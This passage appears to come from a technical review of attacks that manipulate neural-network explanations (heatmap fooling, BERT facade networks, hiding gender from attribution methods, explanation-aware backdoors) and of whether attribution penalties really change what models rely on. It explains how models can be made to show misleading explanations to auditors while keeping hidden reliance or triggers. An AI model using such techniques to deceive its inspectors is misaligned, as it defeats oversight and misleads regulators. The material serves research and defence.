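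Anders and colleagues found such weights for classifiers of images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. A year earlier, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) had done the same in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* for VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, three standard networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

### Fine-tuning towards a chosen heatmap

Heo and his co-authors took networks that had already learned ImageNet and trained them a little further, a step known as fine-tuning, to minimise

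$$\mathcal{L}_C(w) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F(w, w_0).$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights and $w_0$ for the original ones. The first term is the cross-entropy on the training images. The second, the fooling loss, measures how far the explanations are from the ones the manipulator wants, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The first term of Anders and colleagues' objective keeps each output close to its old value, but this objective has no such term. The cross-entropy favors only correct labels, so a fine-tuned network can change its predictions for particular images and still be about as accurate as before.

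Three versions of the fooling loss aim for an uninformative heatmap, which Heo and colleagues call passive fooling. The location version asks for the same picture every time:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r}\,\|h_i(w)-m\|^2 ,$$

where $h_i(w)$ is the heatmap for image $i$ and its correct class, $r$ is the number of values in it, and $m$ is a fixed map with ones in some region, such as the border, and zeros elsewhere. The top-$k$ version adds up the absolute scores of the pixels that ranked in the top $k$% under the original weights, so minimising it pushes down whatever used to score highest. The centre-of-mass version finds the average position of a heatmap's scores and rewards the network for moving it far from where it was.

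Active fooling aims for a false heatmap instead. For two classes $c_1$ and $c_2$ that appear in the same image, it swaps their explanations:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r}\Big(\|h_{c_1}(w)-h_{c_2}(w_0)\|^2+\|h_{c_1}(w_0)-h_{c_2}(w)\|^2\Big).$$

The two classes were African elephants and fire trucks. For this term the researchers built 2 by 2 image grids with two photographs of each class, and varied the photographs' positions so that the network could not memorise where each class appeared.

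Networks were trained to change their Grad-CAM and LRP explanations. LRP was easier to manipulate when computed only back to the last convolutional layer, so training used that coarser version. The full-resolution LRP maps changed too.

### How often it worked

They counted an image as a success if its fooling loss, or a similar quantity, fell within a range they had chosen. For the location version, the mean squared distance from $m$ had to be at most 0.2. The table gives the share of 10,000 validation images that met the criterion. Each cell gives figures for VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, in that order, and the last column shows whether the manipulation carried over to the method that the fooling loss did not include.

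| Version | Method in the fooling loss | Fooled on that method | Fooled on the other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89%, 97%, 82% | 6%, 1%, 0% |
| Location | LRP | 88%, 83%, 27% | 1%, 42%, 36% |
| Top-$k$ | Grad-CAM | 96%, 100%, 98% | 31%, 5%, 2% |
| Top-$k$ | LRP | 96%, 62%, 54% | 32%, 46%, 62% |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81%, 67%, 73% | 66%, 1%, 22% |
| Centre of mass | LRP | 100%, 63%, 52% | 50%, 66%, 67% |

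Heo and his co-authors found that training a network to fool a particular explanation method usually worked. Networks trained to fool LRP often fooled Grad-CAM too, but networks trained to fool Grad-CAM rarely fooled LRP. The researchers think the manipulation carries over because all these methods use gradients in some form, but they don't explain the asymmetry.

The absolute percentages depend on the chosen ranges. In the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2019), one reviewer asked for a direct measure of how much the heatmaps had changed, such as a rank correlation. This would have been easier to compare across versions, but it would not have shown whether a heatmap had moved to the border or elsewhere.

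Heo and his co-authors reported that accuracy fell by around 2 points for top-1 (how often the network's first guess is right) and 1 point for top-5 (how often the right class is among its five best guesses). The largest losses were 3.1 and 1.6 points, both on ResNet50 with the location version and LRP, and the smallest were 0.2 and 0.1. These figures don't show how many individual predictions changed, since new errors and new correct answers cancel in an average.

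The swap worked less reliably. It counted as successful if the new elephant heatmap's rank correlation with the old fire-truck heatmap was at least 0.5 higher than its correlation with the old elephant heatmap. On 200 new grids, VGG19 trained against LRP passed about 95% of the time for both classes. ResNet50 trained against Grad-CAM passed 76% of the time for elephants and 87.5% for fire trucks. DenseNet121 never exceeded 4%. A reviewer doubted that results from a single pair of classes in artificial grids are strong evidence about two objects in one photograph. The paper does show one real photograph, of a circus elephant pulling a fire truck, in which the explanation for "Indian elephant" moved to the truck.

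SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, was much harder to manipulate. On VGG19, producing a convincing false SmoothGrad map lowered top-5 accuracy by about 10 points. Adversarial training gave no protection. ResNet50 remained vulnerable to the location version even when adversarial training continued throughout the manipulation, and its accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images held steady.

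### Does the fooled network still use the same pixels?

A manipulated heatmap is misleading only if the network has not changed in the way the heatmap suggests. To check this, Heo and colleagues gradually overwrote parts of each image, in the order a heatmap ranked them, and recorded how far the predicted class's score fell. If the heatmap marks what the network uses, the score should fall quickly. They ran this test on 10,000 validation images with DenseNet121, before and after top-$k$ fooling against Grad-CAM, ordering the parts by the original network's heatmap, by the fooled network's heatmap, or at random.

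When the perturbations followed the order given by the original heatmap, the two networks' scores fell almost identically. When they followed the fooled heatmap, both scores fell more slowly than with a random order. The fooled network therefore still depended on the regions that the original heatmap marked, and the fooled heatmap marked regions that mattered less than random ones.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can change a network's explanations without changing what the network relies on. But it covers one network, one version of the fooling loss and one explanation method. It also concerns averages over large regions, so a network could pass the test even if fine-tuning had changed its response to a small object such as a hospital tag.

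Their motivating example is a regulator who checks an income classifier for accuracy and bias. They trained a network with eight convolutional layers on the Adult data, a standard set of census records for predicting whether a person has a high income. LRP gave high scores to race and sex. They then applied the location version with zeros at those two features. The explanation no longer highlighted either feature, and accuracy stayed at 76.8%.

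The example is weaker than it looks. About three quarters of the people in these data have low incomes, so a classifier that ignored every feature and always predicted a low income would score almost as well. Heo and his co-authors did not test whether the altered classifier still responded to race or sex, but inferred that it did from the results on photographs. A NeurIPS reviewer had asked whether, if the new explanation made sense, "maybe the lazy developer fixed it", and the income experiment does not rule this out.

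### A second network that supplies the gradients

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, found in preliminary experiments that fine-tuning of this kind noticeably lowered the accuracy of text models. So they left the original model $f_{\text{orig}}$ as it was and added the output of a second, smaller network $g$, which they call the facade:

$$\tilde f(y\mid x) = f_{\text{orig}}(y\mid x) + g(y\mid x).$$

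They trained the facade for two properties. Its output should be uniform, meaning that it gives every class the same score, and its gradient should be large at the words the manipulator wants to highlight. Their attribution for word $i$ is its share of the total,

$$a_i = \frac{|\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L}\cdot x_i|}{\sum_j |\nabla_{x_j}\mathcal{L}\cdot x_j|},$$

where $x_i$ is the word's embedding and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the model's own prediction.

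The predictions stay the same because softmax ignores any number added equally to every class's score.

The attributions change because the facade's gradient is added to the original model's. Suppose the original model gives the words of "a solid examination" the values 1, 8 and 3 before they are divided by their total, so "solid" receives 67% of the attribution. If the facade adds 100 to the first word and nothing to the others, the values become 101, 8 and 3, and "a" receives 90%. The original model's gradient is still in the sum but is now a small part of it.

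These two properties seem to conflict, since a function that always returns the same value has no slope. They are compatible because the facade has to be uniform only at real sentences. Imagine that words were whole numbers on a line and that the facade changed the difference between two class scores by

$$\frac{100}{2\pi}\sin(2\pi x).$$

This function is zero at every whole number, so no prediction changes, but its slope there is 100. The facade similarly uses the gaps between the embeddings of real words. Adding the same function to every class score would not affect the attributions, because they come from the loss. To change them, the difference between the class scores has to be steep at the points where it is close to zero.

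Wang and her colleagues merged their facades with BERT, a Google language model that they had fine-tuned for each task. One facade targeted the first word of the input, and another targeted stop words such as "the" and "of". The table gives the results for the first-word facade. "Top word" is the share of inputs in which the first word received the highest attribution.

| Task | Accuracy, original and merged | Top word by gradient, original and merged | Top word by integrated gradients, original and merged |
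|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92.7%, 92.8% | 8.3%, 99.5% | 2.2%, 2.8% |
| Inference (does one sentence follow from another?) | 90.7%, 90.5% | 0.6%, 98.3% | 0.3%, 2.5% |
| Question answering (exact match) | 77.0%, 77.0% | 0.5%, 49.0% | 5.6%, 5.6% |
| Surgeon or physician, from a biography | 95.9%, 95.5% | 5.8%, 97.4% | 1.0%, 2.9% |

The merged model made the same predictions as the original on 99% of the sentiment examples and 98% of the inference examples, which is a stricter test than equal accuracy. Question answering was harder to manipulate. The highest-attributed word was one the facade targeted only about half the time, and the stop-word version lowered exact-match accuracy from 77.0% to 73.4%. SmoothGrad had been hard to manipulate on VGG19, but on the text model it was almost as easy to manipulate as the plain gradient, with 98.3% success on sentiment. One of many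 differences that could explain this is that the text model had an extra network for producing gradients, while VGG19 used the same weights for its predictions and its gradients.

Integrated gradients barely changed, probably because of completeness. Their scores must sum to the change in the model's output between the baseline and the input, and a facade whose output hardly changes between those two points adds little to that sum. In the sine example, the average slope between 0 and any whole number is exactly zero. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the result to the requirement that integrated gradients be the same for any two models that agree on all inputs, since their merged model nearly agrees with the original. That can't be the whole reason, because two models that agree on all inputs also have the same plain gradient, which changed a great deal.

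Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so large positive and negative scores could still cancel. Integrated gradients also became less resistant to manipulation when Wang and her colleagues first fine-tuned the original sentiment model to have small gradients everywhere. After this step, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of the reviews.

The facades also affected two methods that use gradients to choose which words to change. Input reduction repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest attribution until the prediction changes, so the remaining words should be the ones that matter. With the stop-word facade, stop words made up 61.5% of the remaining words in sentiment analysis, up from 21.7%. HotFlip replaces the words that seem most important until the prediction flips. For the original sentiment model, one replacement was enough in 31.7% of cases. With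 the first-word facade, HotFlip usually replaced the first word first, which didn't flip the prediction, and about the same share of cases (31.4%) needed two replacements.

In the biography task, the researchers cut the number of female surgeons and male physicians in the data by a factor of ten to encourage the classifier to rely on gender. Pronouns such as "he" and "her" initially received 15% more attribution than the average word. The researchers then merged the classifier with the stop-word facade, reused from the sentiment task, and pronouns received 56% less than average. Under integrated gradients, pronouns still received 54% more than average after merging.

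Of these manipulations, this one leaves the least doubt that the hidden reliance remains, because the merged model contains the original classifier unchanged. Swapping "he" for "she" gives another real sentence, and if the facade is uniform on both sentences, the swap has exactly the same effect on the merged model's prediction as on the original's.

### Hiding one feature from six methods

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, worked with tables of personal data: census incomes, German credit records, a bank's marketing records, and COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants will reoffend. They fine-tuned small networks to minimise

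$$\mathcal{L} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\,\big\|\nabla_{X_{:,j}}\mathcal{L}\big\|_1 ,$$

where $X_{:,j}$ is the column for the sensitive feature, such as gender, and $\alpha = 3$. The penalty adds up the absolute gradients of the loss with respect to that feature over all training examples. It is nearly the penalty of Ross and colleagues with a mask over one column, except that it takes absolute values where theirs squares the gradients, and it differentiates the loss on the true label where theirs differentiates the sum over all classes.

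They then ranked the features by six explanation methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient), LIME, and SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution to a prediction. Ranks are a sensible measure because a network could lower a feature's score by shrinking all its gradients together, which would not change the ranks. On the census data with five hidden layers, the average rank of gender fell under every method. It went from 3.9 to 11.4 under integrated gradients and from 4.4 to 10.6 under LIME, where 13 is the rank of the least important feature. The effect also appeared on test data not used in the fine-tuning.

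The networks themselves changed more than those of Wang and colleagues. Test accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points on average, depending on the dataset and the feature, and 7% to 19% of test predictions differed from the original network's, so it is hard to describe the result as the same model with a new explanation.

Dimanov and colleagues give two reasons to think that the fine-tuned networks still used the sensitive feature. The networks were more accurate than networks trained with the feature held constant, and their fairness scores did not match those of networks that ignored the feature. These scores measured, for example, how often men and women received the favourable outcome and how often deserving men and women did. Fine-tuning made some networks less fair and others fairer, with no consistent pattern.

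Both kinds of evidence are indirect. Accuracy can differ for reasons other than use of the feature, and fairness measures compare outcomes, which may be unequal even if gender has no influence. In their own example, a model that ignores gender judges four men correctly and wrongly turns down the only woman, so deserving men succeed 100% of the time and deserving women 0%.

The fall in rank under LIME suggests that some of the networks did change. LIME perturbs the record and doesn't use the gradient, so a network that was merely flat at the recorded values would probably still look sensitive to gender. The penalty may have weakened the response to gender, or moved the reliance to proxies (unpenalised features that carry the same information). Dimanov and his co-authors suggest that proxies may have caused the erratic fairness results, because a marital status of "husband" or "wife" reveals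 gender. They think it more likely that the derivatives became small while the model stayed largely the same, but they also plotted the average output against the sensitive feature and found that fine-tuning could change this curve considerably.

### Backdoors that also change the explanation

A backdoor is a hidden behavior trained into a network, which acts normally until the input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Defenders hoped that explanations would expose backdoors, since a heatmap should highlight the sticker. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, showed that a backdoor can control the explanation as well. On CIFAR-10, they tested triggers that change only the explanation, triggers that change both the prediction and the explanation, and triggers that change the prediction while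 keeping the explanation the same as the original network's.

The ResNet20 that Noppel and colleagues attacked was 91.9% accurate before manipulation, and the manipulated versions scored between 90.9% and 92.0% on images without the trigger. When the backdoor controlled both prediction and explanation, the trigger produced the attacker's label at least 99.6% of the time. When the backdoor was meant to change only the explanation, it also changed some predictions, and accuracy on images with the trigger fell to about 89% for Grad-CAM and for a method based on LRP, and to 82–87% for the plain gradient. One network could hold four triggers, each with its own false explanation. The plain gradient was again the hardest to control, because its heatmaps drifted noticeably from the originals even on clean images. Noppel and colleagues also backdoored an Android malware detector, so that a malicious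 app with the trigger was classified as harmless and the explanation highlighted its harmless features.

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, compared 36 manipulated networks with their originals, layer by layer, to find where such backdoors are located. The weights had changed only slightly throughout. Much of the manipulation used batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each channel between layers using learned parameters, and very small changes to these parameters were enough to host a backdoor. When the researchers removed the batch normalisation layers or froze their learned parameters, the backdoors still worked, but the other weights had to change more.

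Their defence discards the learned factors at test time and rescales each channel using only the current batch of images. With Grad-CAM and the LRP-based method, the attacker's label then appeared in at most about 1% of cases instead of all of them, and the explanations moved back close to the originals. The plain gradient recovered less well, and one of the backdoors still worked 57% of the time with this method on a dataset of traffic signs. The defence works best with batches of more than about five images and does not help networks without batch normalisation. Kadir and colleagues also tested a form of smoothing proposed by others, which replaces ReLU with a rounded version during training, but all three kinds of backdoor still succeeded.

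More recent work has produced misleading maps that are less conspicuous. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) trained networks to highlight the edges of the image in class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. These false maps were about as concentrated as those of networks trained on regions that people had marked as important, so an inspector could not spot them by how widely the highlighting spread.

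### What an inspector could notice

The four manipulations need different things and leave different traces.

| Manipulation | What the manipulator needs | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning towards a chosen heatmap | The weights and labelled training data | Up to 3.1 points less accuracy, and odd heatmaps if the target is odd |
| Facade network | The weights and a second trained network, which can be reused across tasks | A larger model, and integrated gradients that disagree with the plain gradient |
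| Penalty on one sensitive feature | The weights and training data | 7–19% of predictions differ from the original's |
| Explanation-aware backdoor | Control of the training process and images with the trigger | Almost none on inputs without the trigger |

Most of these traces can be seen only by comparing the network with the original. A regulator who receives one classifier can't know that it used to be two points more accurate. If the regulator also had the original, comparing the two files would show that someone had changed the weights, but not what the change does. Heo and colleagues argue that an owner would not normally hand over the original model or the training data.

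Merging the facade with BERT widens the model's layers from 768 units to 1,024. The larger standard BERT has the same width, and its code can load the merged model directly, so the dimensions alone would not look suspicious. An inspector could still see in the weights that each layer initially consists of two blocks that do not interact. Wang and her colleagues think a developer could disguise this pattern, but they did not study this in depth.

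Without the original network, an inspector can test whether the explanations are stable. Heo and his co-authors added random noise to the weights of a manipulated ResNet50, reasoning that a delicate manipulation would break before the predictions did. Accuracy fell in the same way as for the original network, and the false heatmaps largely survived. One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether further training on the original task would remove the manipulation, and the published experiments do not resolve this. Wang and her colleagues point out that further training also changes an unmanipulated model, so a new explanation afterwards would not prove tampering.

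They recommend using several explanation methods that work as differently as possible. Comparing methods would expose their own facade, since integrated gradients disagreed with the plain gradient and methods such as LIME do not use gradients. But it would have missed the manipulation in the networks of Dimanov and colleagues, where all six methods ranked gender near the bottom.

Defences have mostly addressed threats other than the kind of fine-tuning that Heo et al. introduced. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists 19 defences, about half of which guard against altered inputs, and links only one to this kind of fine-tuning.

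## What the manipulation results do and do not imply for penalties

Dimanov and colleagues designed their loss as an attack, but a developer who wanted a credit model to stop using gender could have written almost the same formula. Their paper compares the loss with a gradient penalty that other researchers had used to make heatmaps less noisy. If this kind of training can either hide a model's use of a feature or remove it, a developer who sees a low attribution score needs a way to tell which has happened.

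### The two losses side by side

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, take a general formula for training on explanations from a survey by Gao and colleagues:

$$\min_f\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(f) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\big(\xi(f), \tilde E\big),$$

where $\xi(f)$ is the model's explanation and $\tilde E$ is the explanation a person wants to see. The fooling losses also fit this formula. In the location version, $\tilde E$ is the fixed map $m$. If $m$ is zero at the marked features and the loss ignores all the others, the squared distance between heatmap and map is the sum of the marked features' squared scores, which is an attribution penalty.

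| Objective | Starting weights | Task term | Explanation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | Untrained | Cross-entropy on the labels | Squared gradients of the marked features |
| Loss of Dimanov and colleagues | Trained | Cross-entropy on the labels | Absolute gradients of one column |
| Location fooling, Heo and colleagues | Trained | Cross-entropy on the labels | Squared distance from a chosen heatmap |
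| Manipulation by Anders and colleagues | Trained | Squared distance from the old outputs | Squared distance from a chosen heatmap |

### The sceptical argument

The resemblance suggests an argument against trusting a low penalty:

1. A fooling loss and an attribution penalty have the same form, a task term plus a weighted explanation term.
2. Some models make both terms small and still rely on the marked features.
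3. Training may reach such models.

Therefore a low penalty at the end of training does not show that the model relies less on the marked features.

The objectives used in the fooling experiments resemble penalized training objectives in form, which makes the experiments relevant to penalties. The resemblance proves nothing by itself, since many objectives have two terms.

The theorems of Anders and colleagues only partly support the existence of such models, because the predictions fix some of the marked feature's gradient if that feature varies by itself in the data. A flexible network, unlike a linear model, may still be flat in that feature at every training example and change in between, though the theorems do not require this.

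Whether training with an attribution penalty produces such models is an empirical question. In the manipulation studies, researchers produced them on purpose, mostly starting from networks that already relied on the feature. Their results are evidence that gradient descent can find such weights, but not that it usually does when a developer trains with a penalty.

A single counterexample is enough to show that low attribution scores on a feature do not establish that the model relies little on it. This does not imply that penalties fail. On the decoy digits of Ross and colleagues, a penalty restored the test accuracy lost to the patches, so training with the penalty did reduce reliance on them.

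### How fooling differs from training with a penalty

Anders and colleagues required the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a 90% probability of pneumonia, partly because of the hospital tag. If a copy stops using the tag but must still output 90%, it has to make up the difference from other features. A network trained on labels may instead become less sure, or learn more from the lungs. Output matching therefore discourages the network from dropping the tag, which is the change the developer wants.

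This difference doesn't apply to all the manipulations. The fooling losses used by Heo and colleagues and by Dimanov and colleagues include labels, so their networks could have stopped using the feature. These results are more relevant to a developer, but they are less certain evidence that the networks still relied on the feature.

A penalty applied from the beginning of training also differs from manipulation because it acts before the network has settled on a feature, while a manipulator starts from a network that already uses it. But developers also apply penalties to trained models. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which a person corrects a trained model's predictions and explanations, and further training revises the model. One of its research questions is whether this can repair a strongly confounded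 model. In that setting, the developer, like the manipulator, starts from a network that already uses the feature.

The most important difference between the manipulations and a penalty is the target for the explanation. A heatmap in the shape of 42 would not accurately explain any frog classifier, so any model that produces one has a misleading explanation. A penalty instead pushes the attribution at the hospital tag to zero, which a network that ignores the tag satisfies perfectly. A network that still uses the tag can also satisfy the penalty if its explanation is misleading, so the result depends on which solution training finds.

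Dimanov and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect of an attribution penalty depends on its weight $\alpha$ and on the optimiser. With $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 10, fine-tuning lowered the gradient with respect to gender while changing relatively few predictions. Much larger values led to a constant model that ignored every feature. Plain stochastic gradient descent was also much more likely than Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, to produce a constant classifier.

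The fine-tuned networks were more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant, and the gap grew with the number of layers. Proxies do not explain this gap well, because a network trained with a constant gender column can use marital status just as freely. Either the penalty left some of the gender gradient in place, or the deeper networks used gender in ways that did not show up in the gradient at the training points.

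### Three linear cases

Linear scores show when a penalty changes what a model relies on. The cases below are worked examples, not results from the literature. Every feature takes the values 1 and −1 equally often, training minimises the squared error between the score and a target, and the penalty is $\lambda w_s^2$, where $w_s$ is the weight of the spurious feature. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, and switching the spurious feature from −1 to 1 always changes the score by $2w_s$. A low gradient with respect to that feature therefore guarantees low reliance on it, and the only remaining question is whether the score still uses the same information through other features.

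**The spurious feature varies independently.** Suppose loan officers scored past applicants by income plus half of gender, and that gender and income are unrelated. The target is $x_c + 0.5\,x_s$, where $x_c$ is income and $x_s$ is gender. The average squared error is

$$(w_c - 1)^2 + (w_s - 0.5)^2 .$$

Only the weights (1, 0.5) fit the data exactly. Training with the penalty gives $w_s = 0.5/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.05 for $\lambda = 9$. The difference in score between a man and a woman with the same income falls from 1 to 0.1. The average error rises from 0 to $0.45^2$, or about 0.20, because the model no longer fully reproduces the officers' bias. Here a manipulator could not lower the gender gradient without changing predictions, and the worse fit is a sign that the penalty changed the model.

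**The two features always coincide.** Suppose every training X-ray of diseased lungs carries one hospital's tag and every X-ray of healthy lungs carries the other's, so $x_s = x_c$. The target is $x_c$, and the error is $(w_c + w_s - 1)^2$. Any two weights that sum to 1 fit the training data perfectly.

| Weights for lungs and tag | Score for diseased lungs with the usual tag | Score for diseased lungs with the other tag |
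|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

Gradient descent from zero weights ends at 0.5 and 0.5, because both weights receive the same updates. Ross observed a similar outcome in a neural network trained on two features. Both features were positive in one class and negative in the other. Either feature was enough to separate the classes, but the network learned a diagonal boundary that used both.

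In the linear case, any positive $\lambda$ makes (1, 0) the only minimum, so the model stops using the tag and its training predictions don't change. In practice, weight decay works against this by spreading the weight over both features. If weight decay adds $\beta(w_c^2 + w_s^2)$ to the loss, the tag's weight is $\beta/(\lambda+\beta)$ times the lungs' weight. The tag therefore keeps half the lungs' weight when $\lambda = \beta$, and 1% of it when $\lambda = 99\beta$.

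The bank hid its use of gender by moving weights in a direction that changed no prediction on real applicants. The same kind of freedom lets the penalty favor a model that uses the lungs. Without that freedom, as in the loan example with independent features, the penalty can succeed only if the model fits the data worse. Heo and colleagues' 2023 paper on perturbations also starts from the observation that labels often leave the task underspecified and that human explanations supply some of the missing information. Ross suggests using the number of accurate models that rely on different features as a rough measure of a dataset's redundancy.

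**An unmarked proxy copies the spurious feature.** Return to the biased loan officers and add marital status, recorded as "husband" or "wife", so that this column always equals gender. With $w_q$ as its weight, the error is

$$(w_c - 1)^2 + (w_s + w_q - 0.5)^2 .$$

If the mask covers only the gender column, training moves all of gender's weight to marital status and ends at $w_c = 1$, $w_s = 0$ and $w_q = 0.5$. The penalty and the error are both zero, but every applicant gets the same score as before the penalty. Changing the gender column alone has no effect on the score, but a husband still scores 1 more than a wife with the same income.

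An imperfect copy is almost as useful. If marital status matched gender for 90% of applicants, a model trained with a very strong penalty would give marital status a weight of 0.4. Its outputs for men and women with the same income would differ by 0.64 on average, compared with 1 without the penalty.

In both the lung and marital status examples, the penalty moves weight from the marked feature to an unmarked one that carries the same information in the training data. Whether this corrects the model or conceals a problem depends on what the unmarked feature means, which cannot be determined from the loss or the gradients. If the lungs, the tag and an unmarked artefact such as image contrast all coincided, then under a penalty on the tag, weight decay would divide the weight equally between the lungs and the contrast.

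Photographs of skin lesions may contain such a proxy. In the ISIC collection, half of the non-cancerous images contain a coloured patch, and the mask covers only the patch. Heo and colleagues noticed that the images with patches also show the lesion at a consistently smaller scale, which may make them easier to classify even if the network ignores the patch. With a gradient penalty, accuracy on non-cancerous images without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1% but stayed far below the 99.0% for those with one. This gap could come from the scale, remaining reliance on the patch, or both.

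### When the signal covers many pixels

Marking every copy of the spurious feature avoids the proxy problem, but creates another problem if there are many copies. Heo and colleagues consider a linear model with $D$ marked features that all equal the target exactly, and one core feature that equals the target plus noise of variance $1/K$. They show that training with random noise added to the marked features gives each of them a weight of $1/(D+K)$ and the core feature a weight of $K/(D+K)$. For $K = 10$, the core feature has 91% of the weight when there is one marked copy, but only 2.5% when there are 392, which is half the pixels of an MNIST image.

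They present this as a drawback of training on perturbed inputs, but it applies equally to the squared gradient penalty. For a linear score and squared error, adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the marked features raises the expected error by $\sigma^2\sum_d w_d^2$, which is the penalty with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. If $D$ pixels share a total weight $T$ equally, the penalty is

$$\lambda D\left(\frac{T}{D}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda T^2}{D}.$$

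Spreading the signal over 392 pixels therefore divides the penalty by 392, without changing how much the model relies on the region as a whole. A developer who marks large regions needs a larger $\lambda$. The absolute-value penalty of Dimanov and colleagues would not shrink in this way, because it equals $\lambda T$ regardless of how many pixels share the weight.

### Shares, sizes and confidence

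A penalty can act on the size of a feature's gradient or on its share of the total, and each has its own loophole. The bank's manipulated model reduced gender's share by inflating two weights that cancelled each other, and the facade networks of Wang and colleagues overwhelmed the original gradients in a similar way. A penalty on shares would reward both manipulations. But a smaller share can also reflect a real change in how the model decides. If the bank had no tax column and raised the weight of income from 0.1 to 9, gender's share would fall from 90% to 9%, and income would matter more to the bank's decisions.

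A penalty on the sizes of attributions has the opposite problem, because a network can satisfy it by shrinking them all. Dividing all the weights of a linear classifier by ten makes the squared penalty a hundred times smaller but leaves every decision and each feature's share of the attribution unchanged. The cross-entropy loss partly counteracts this shrinking, because it is lower when the network is more confident in the right answer. Heo and colleagues observed that the penalty smooths the whole model when the attribution scores are not normalised.

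They measured both quantities on their own version of the decoy digits, in which half of each image is a decoy that reveals the label. They compared a gradient penalty with interval bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on the output as the masked pixels vary within a range and trains the network to classify correctly even at the worst of those limits.

| Training method | Median size of the masked gradient | Median ratio of masked to unmasked gradient | Test accuracy | Accuracy on the worst digit |
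|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Interval bound propagation | 6.7 | 0.05 | 68.1% | 47.6% |

The gradient penalty looks almost 3,000 times better by size, while interval bound propagation looks five times better by ratio. Neither measure alone would have predicted the networks' accuracies, which were about equal and far above the 15.1% of a network trained without masks. Combining the methods made both measures low and raised accuracy to 96.9%, with 95.0% on the worst digit.

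Changing a model's confidence can also shrink a gradient, because with two classes the gradient of the true class's log-probability contains the factor $1-p$ and that of the summed log-probabilities contains $1-2p$. Suppose a correctly classified example has a raw score of 1, half of which comes from the tag. Multiplying all the weights by $k$ changes neither the decision nor the tag's share of the score.

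| $k$ | Probability of the true class | Tag gradient, true class's log-probability | Tag gradient, summed log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.024 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.017 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0002 | 5.0 |

The last two columns leave out the signs. Once $k$ is above about 1.3, larger weights reduce both the task loss and the penalty on the true class, and only weight decay opposes them. That penalty could fall almost to zero while the tag still contributed half the score. The summed version is harder to reduce by inflating the weights, but it favours uncertain predictions, since it falls even faster as $k$ approaches zero. Penalising the gradient of the probability itself would have both weaknesses, because that gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$.

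Dimanov and colleagues penalise the gradient of the cross-entropy, which is the negative log-probability of the true class, so their networks could have used this loophole. But the loophole can't explain the fall in gender's rank, because the factor $1-p$ multiplies every feature's gradient equally.

With more than two classes, the summed log-probabilities have another gap. For $K$ classes with raw scores $s_k$ and probabilities $p_k$, the gradient of the sum is

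$$\sum_{k}\nabla s_k - K\sum_k p_k\nabla s_k .$$

Suppose a network gives an X-ray a probability close to 1 of being healthy, and the tag's gradient is 0 for "healthy", +1 for "pneumonia" and −1 for "tuberculosis". The expression is then close to 0, but the tag still affects how the network ranks the two diseases, and a large enough change in the tag could make pneumonia the top prediction.

### What researchers have concluded

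Most of the manipulation papers warn people who audit models not to treat explanations as proof of fairness. Researchers who train on explanations disagree about whether attribution penalties work.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that all six methods they tested improve both accuracy and explanations. Their strongest evidence comes from data with decoy patches that match the label in training images but not in test images. The penalty of Ross and colleagues raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8% on digits and from 58.3% to 89.4% on clothing, matching the same network's accuracy without decoys. The score for how strongly the input gradient marked the decoy fell to zero on both datasets. On digits, the same score for LIME fell only from 59.8% to 32.1%, but because accuracy was fully restored, this is weak evidence that the network still relied on the decoy.

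Their results for skin lesions are less clear. The penalty halved the input-gradient score for the patch, from 33.2% to 16.6%, while accuracy went from 88.4% to 88.1%. A penalty on Grad-CAM lowered the Grad-CAM score from 35.2% to 0.9%, again with no gain in accuracy. There is no version of these data without the confounder, so the networks may have stopped using the patch without improving their test accuracy, or they may have changed only their explanations.

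Heo and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that a penalty on explanations of individual examples need not reduce reliance across the whole input space without strong smoothing. Later researchers replaced the gradient with better explanation methods, which may leave fewer loopholes, but the argument applies to any method whose attributions can be low while reliance is high.

Dembinsky and colleagues asked most directly whether these methods change a model's decision strategy or mainly the appearance of its explanations. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background whose subject was associated with the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut agreed with the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images and was random in the main test. Two of their objectives constrain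 attributions. One penalises attribution outside the item of clothing, and the other pulls the heatmap towards the item's outline.

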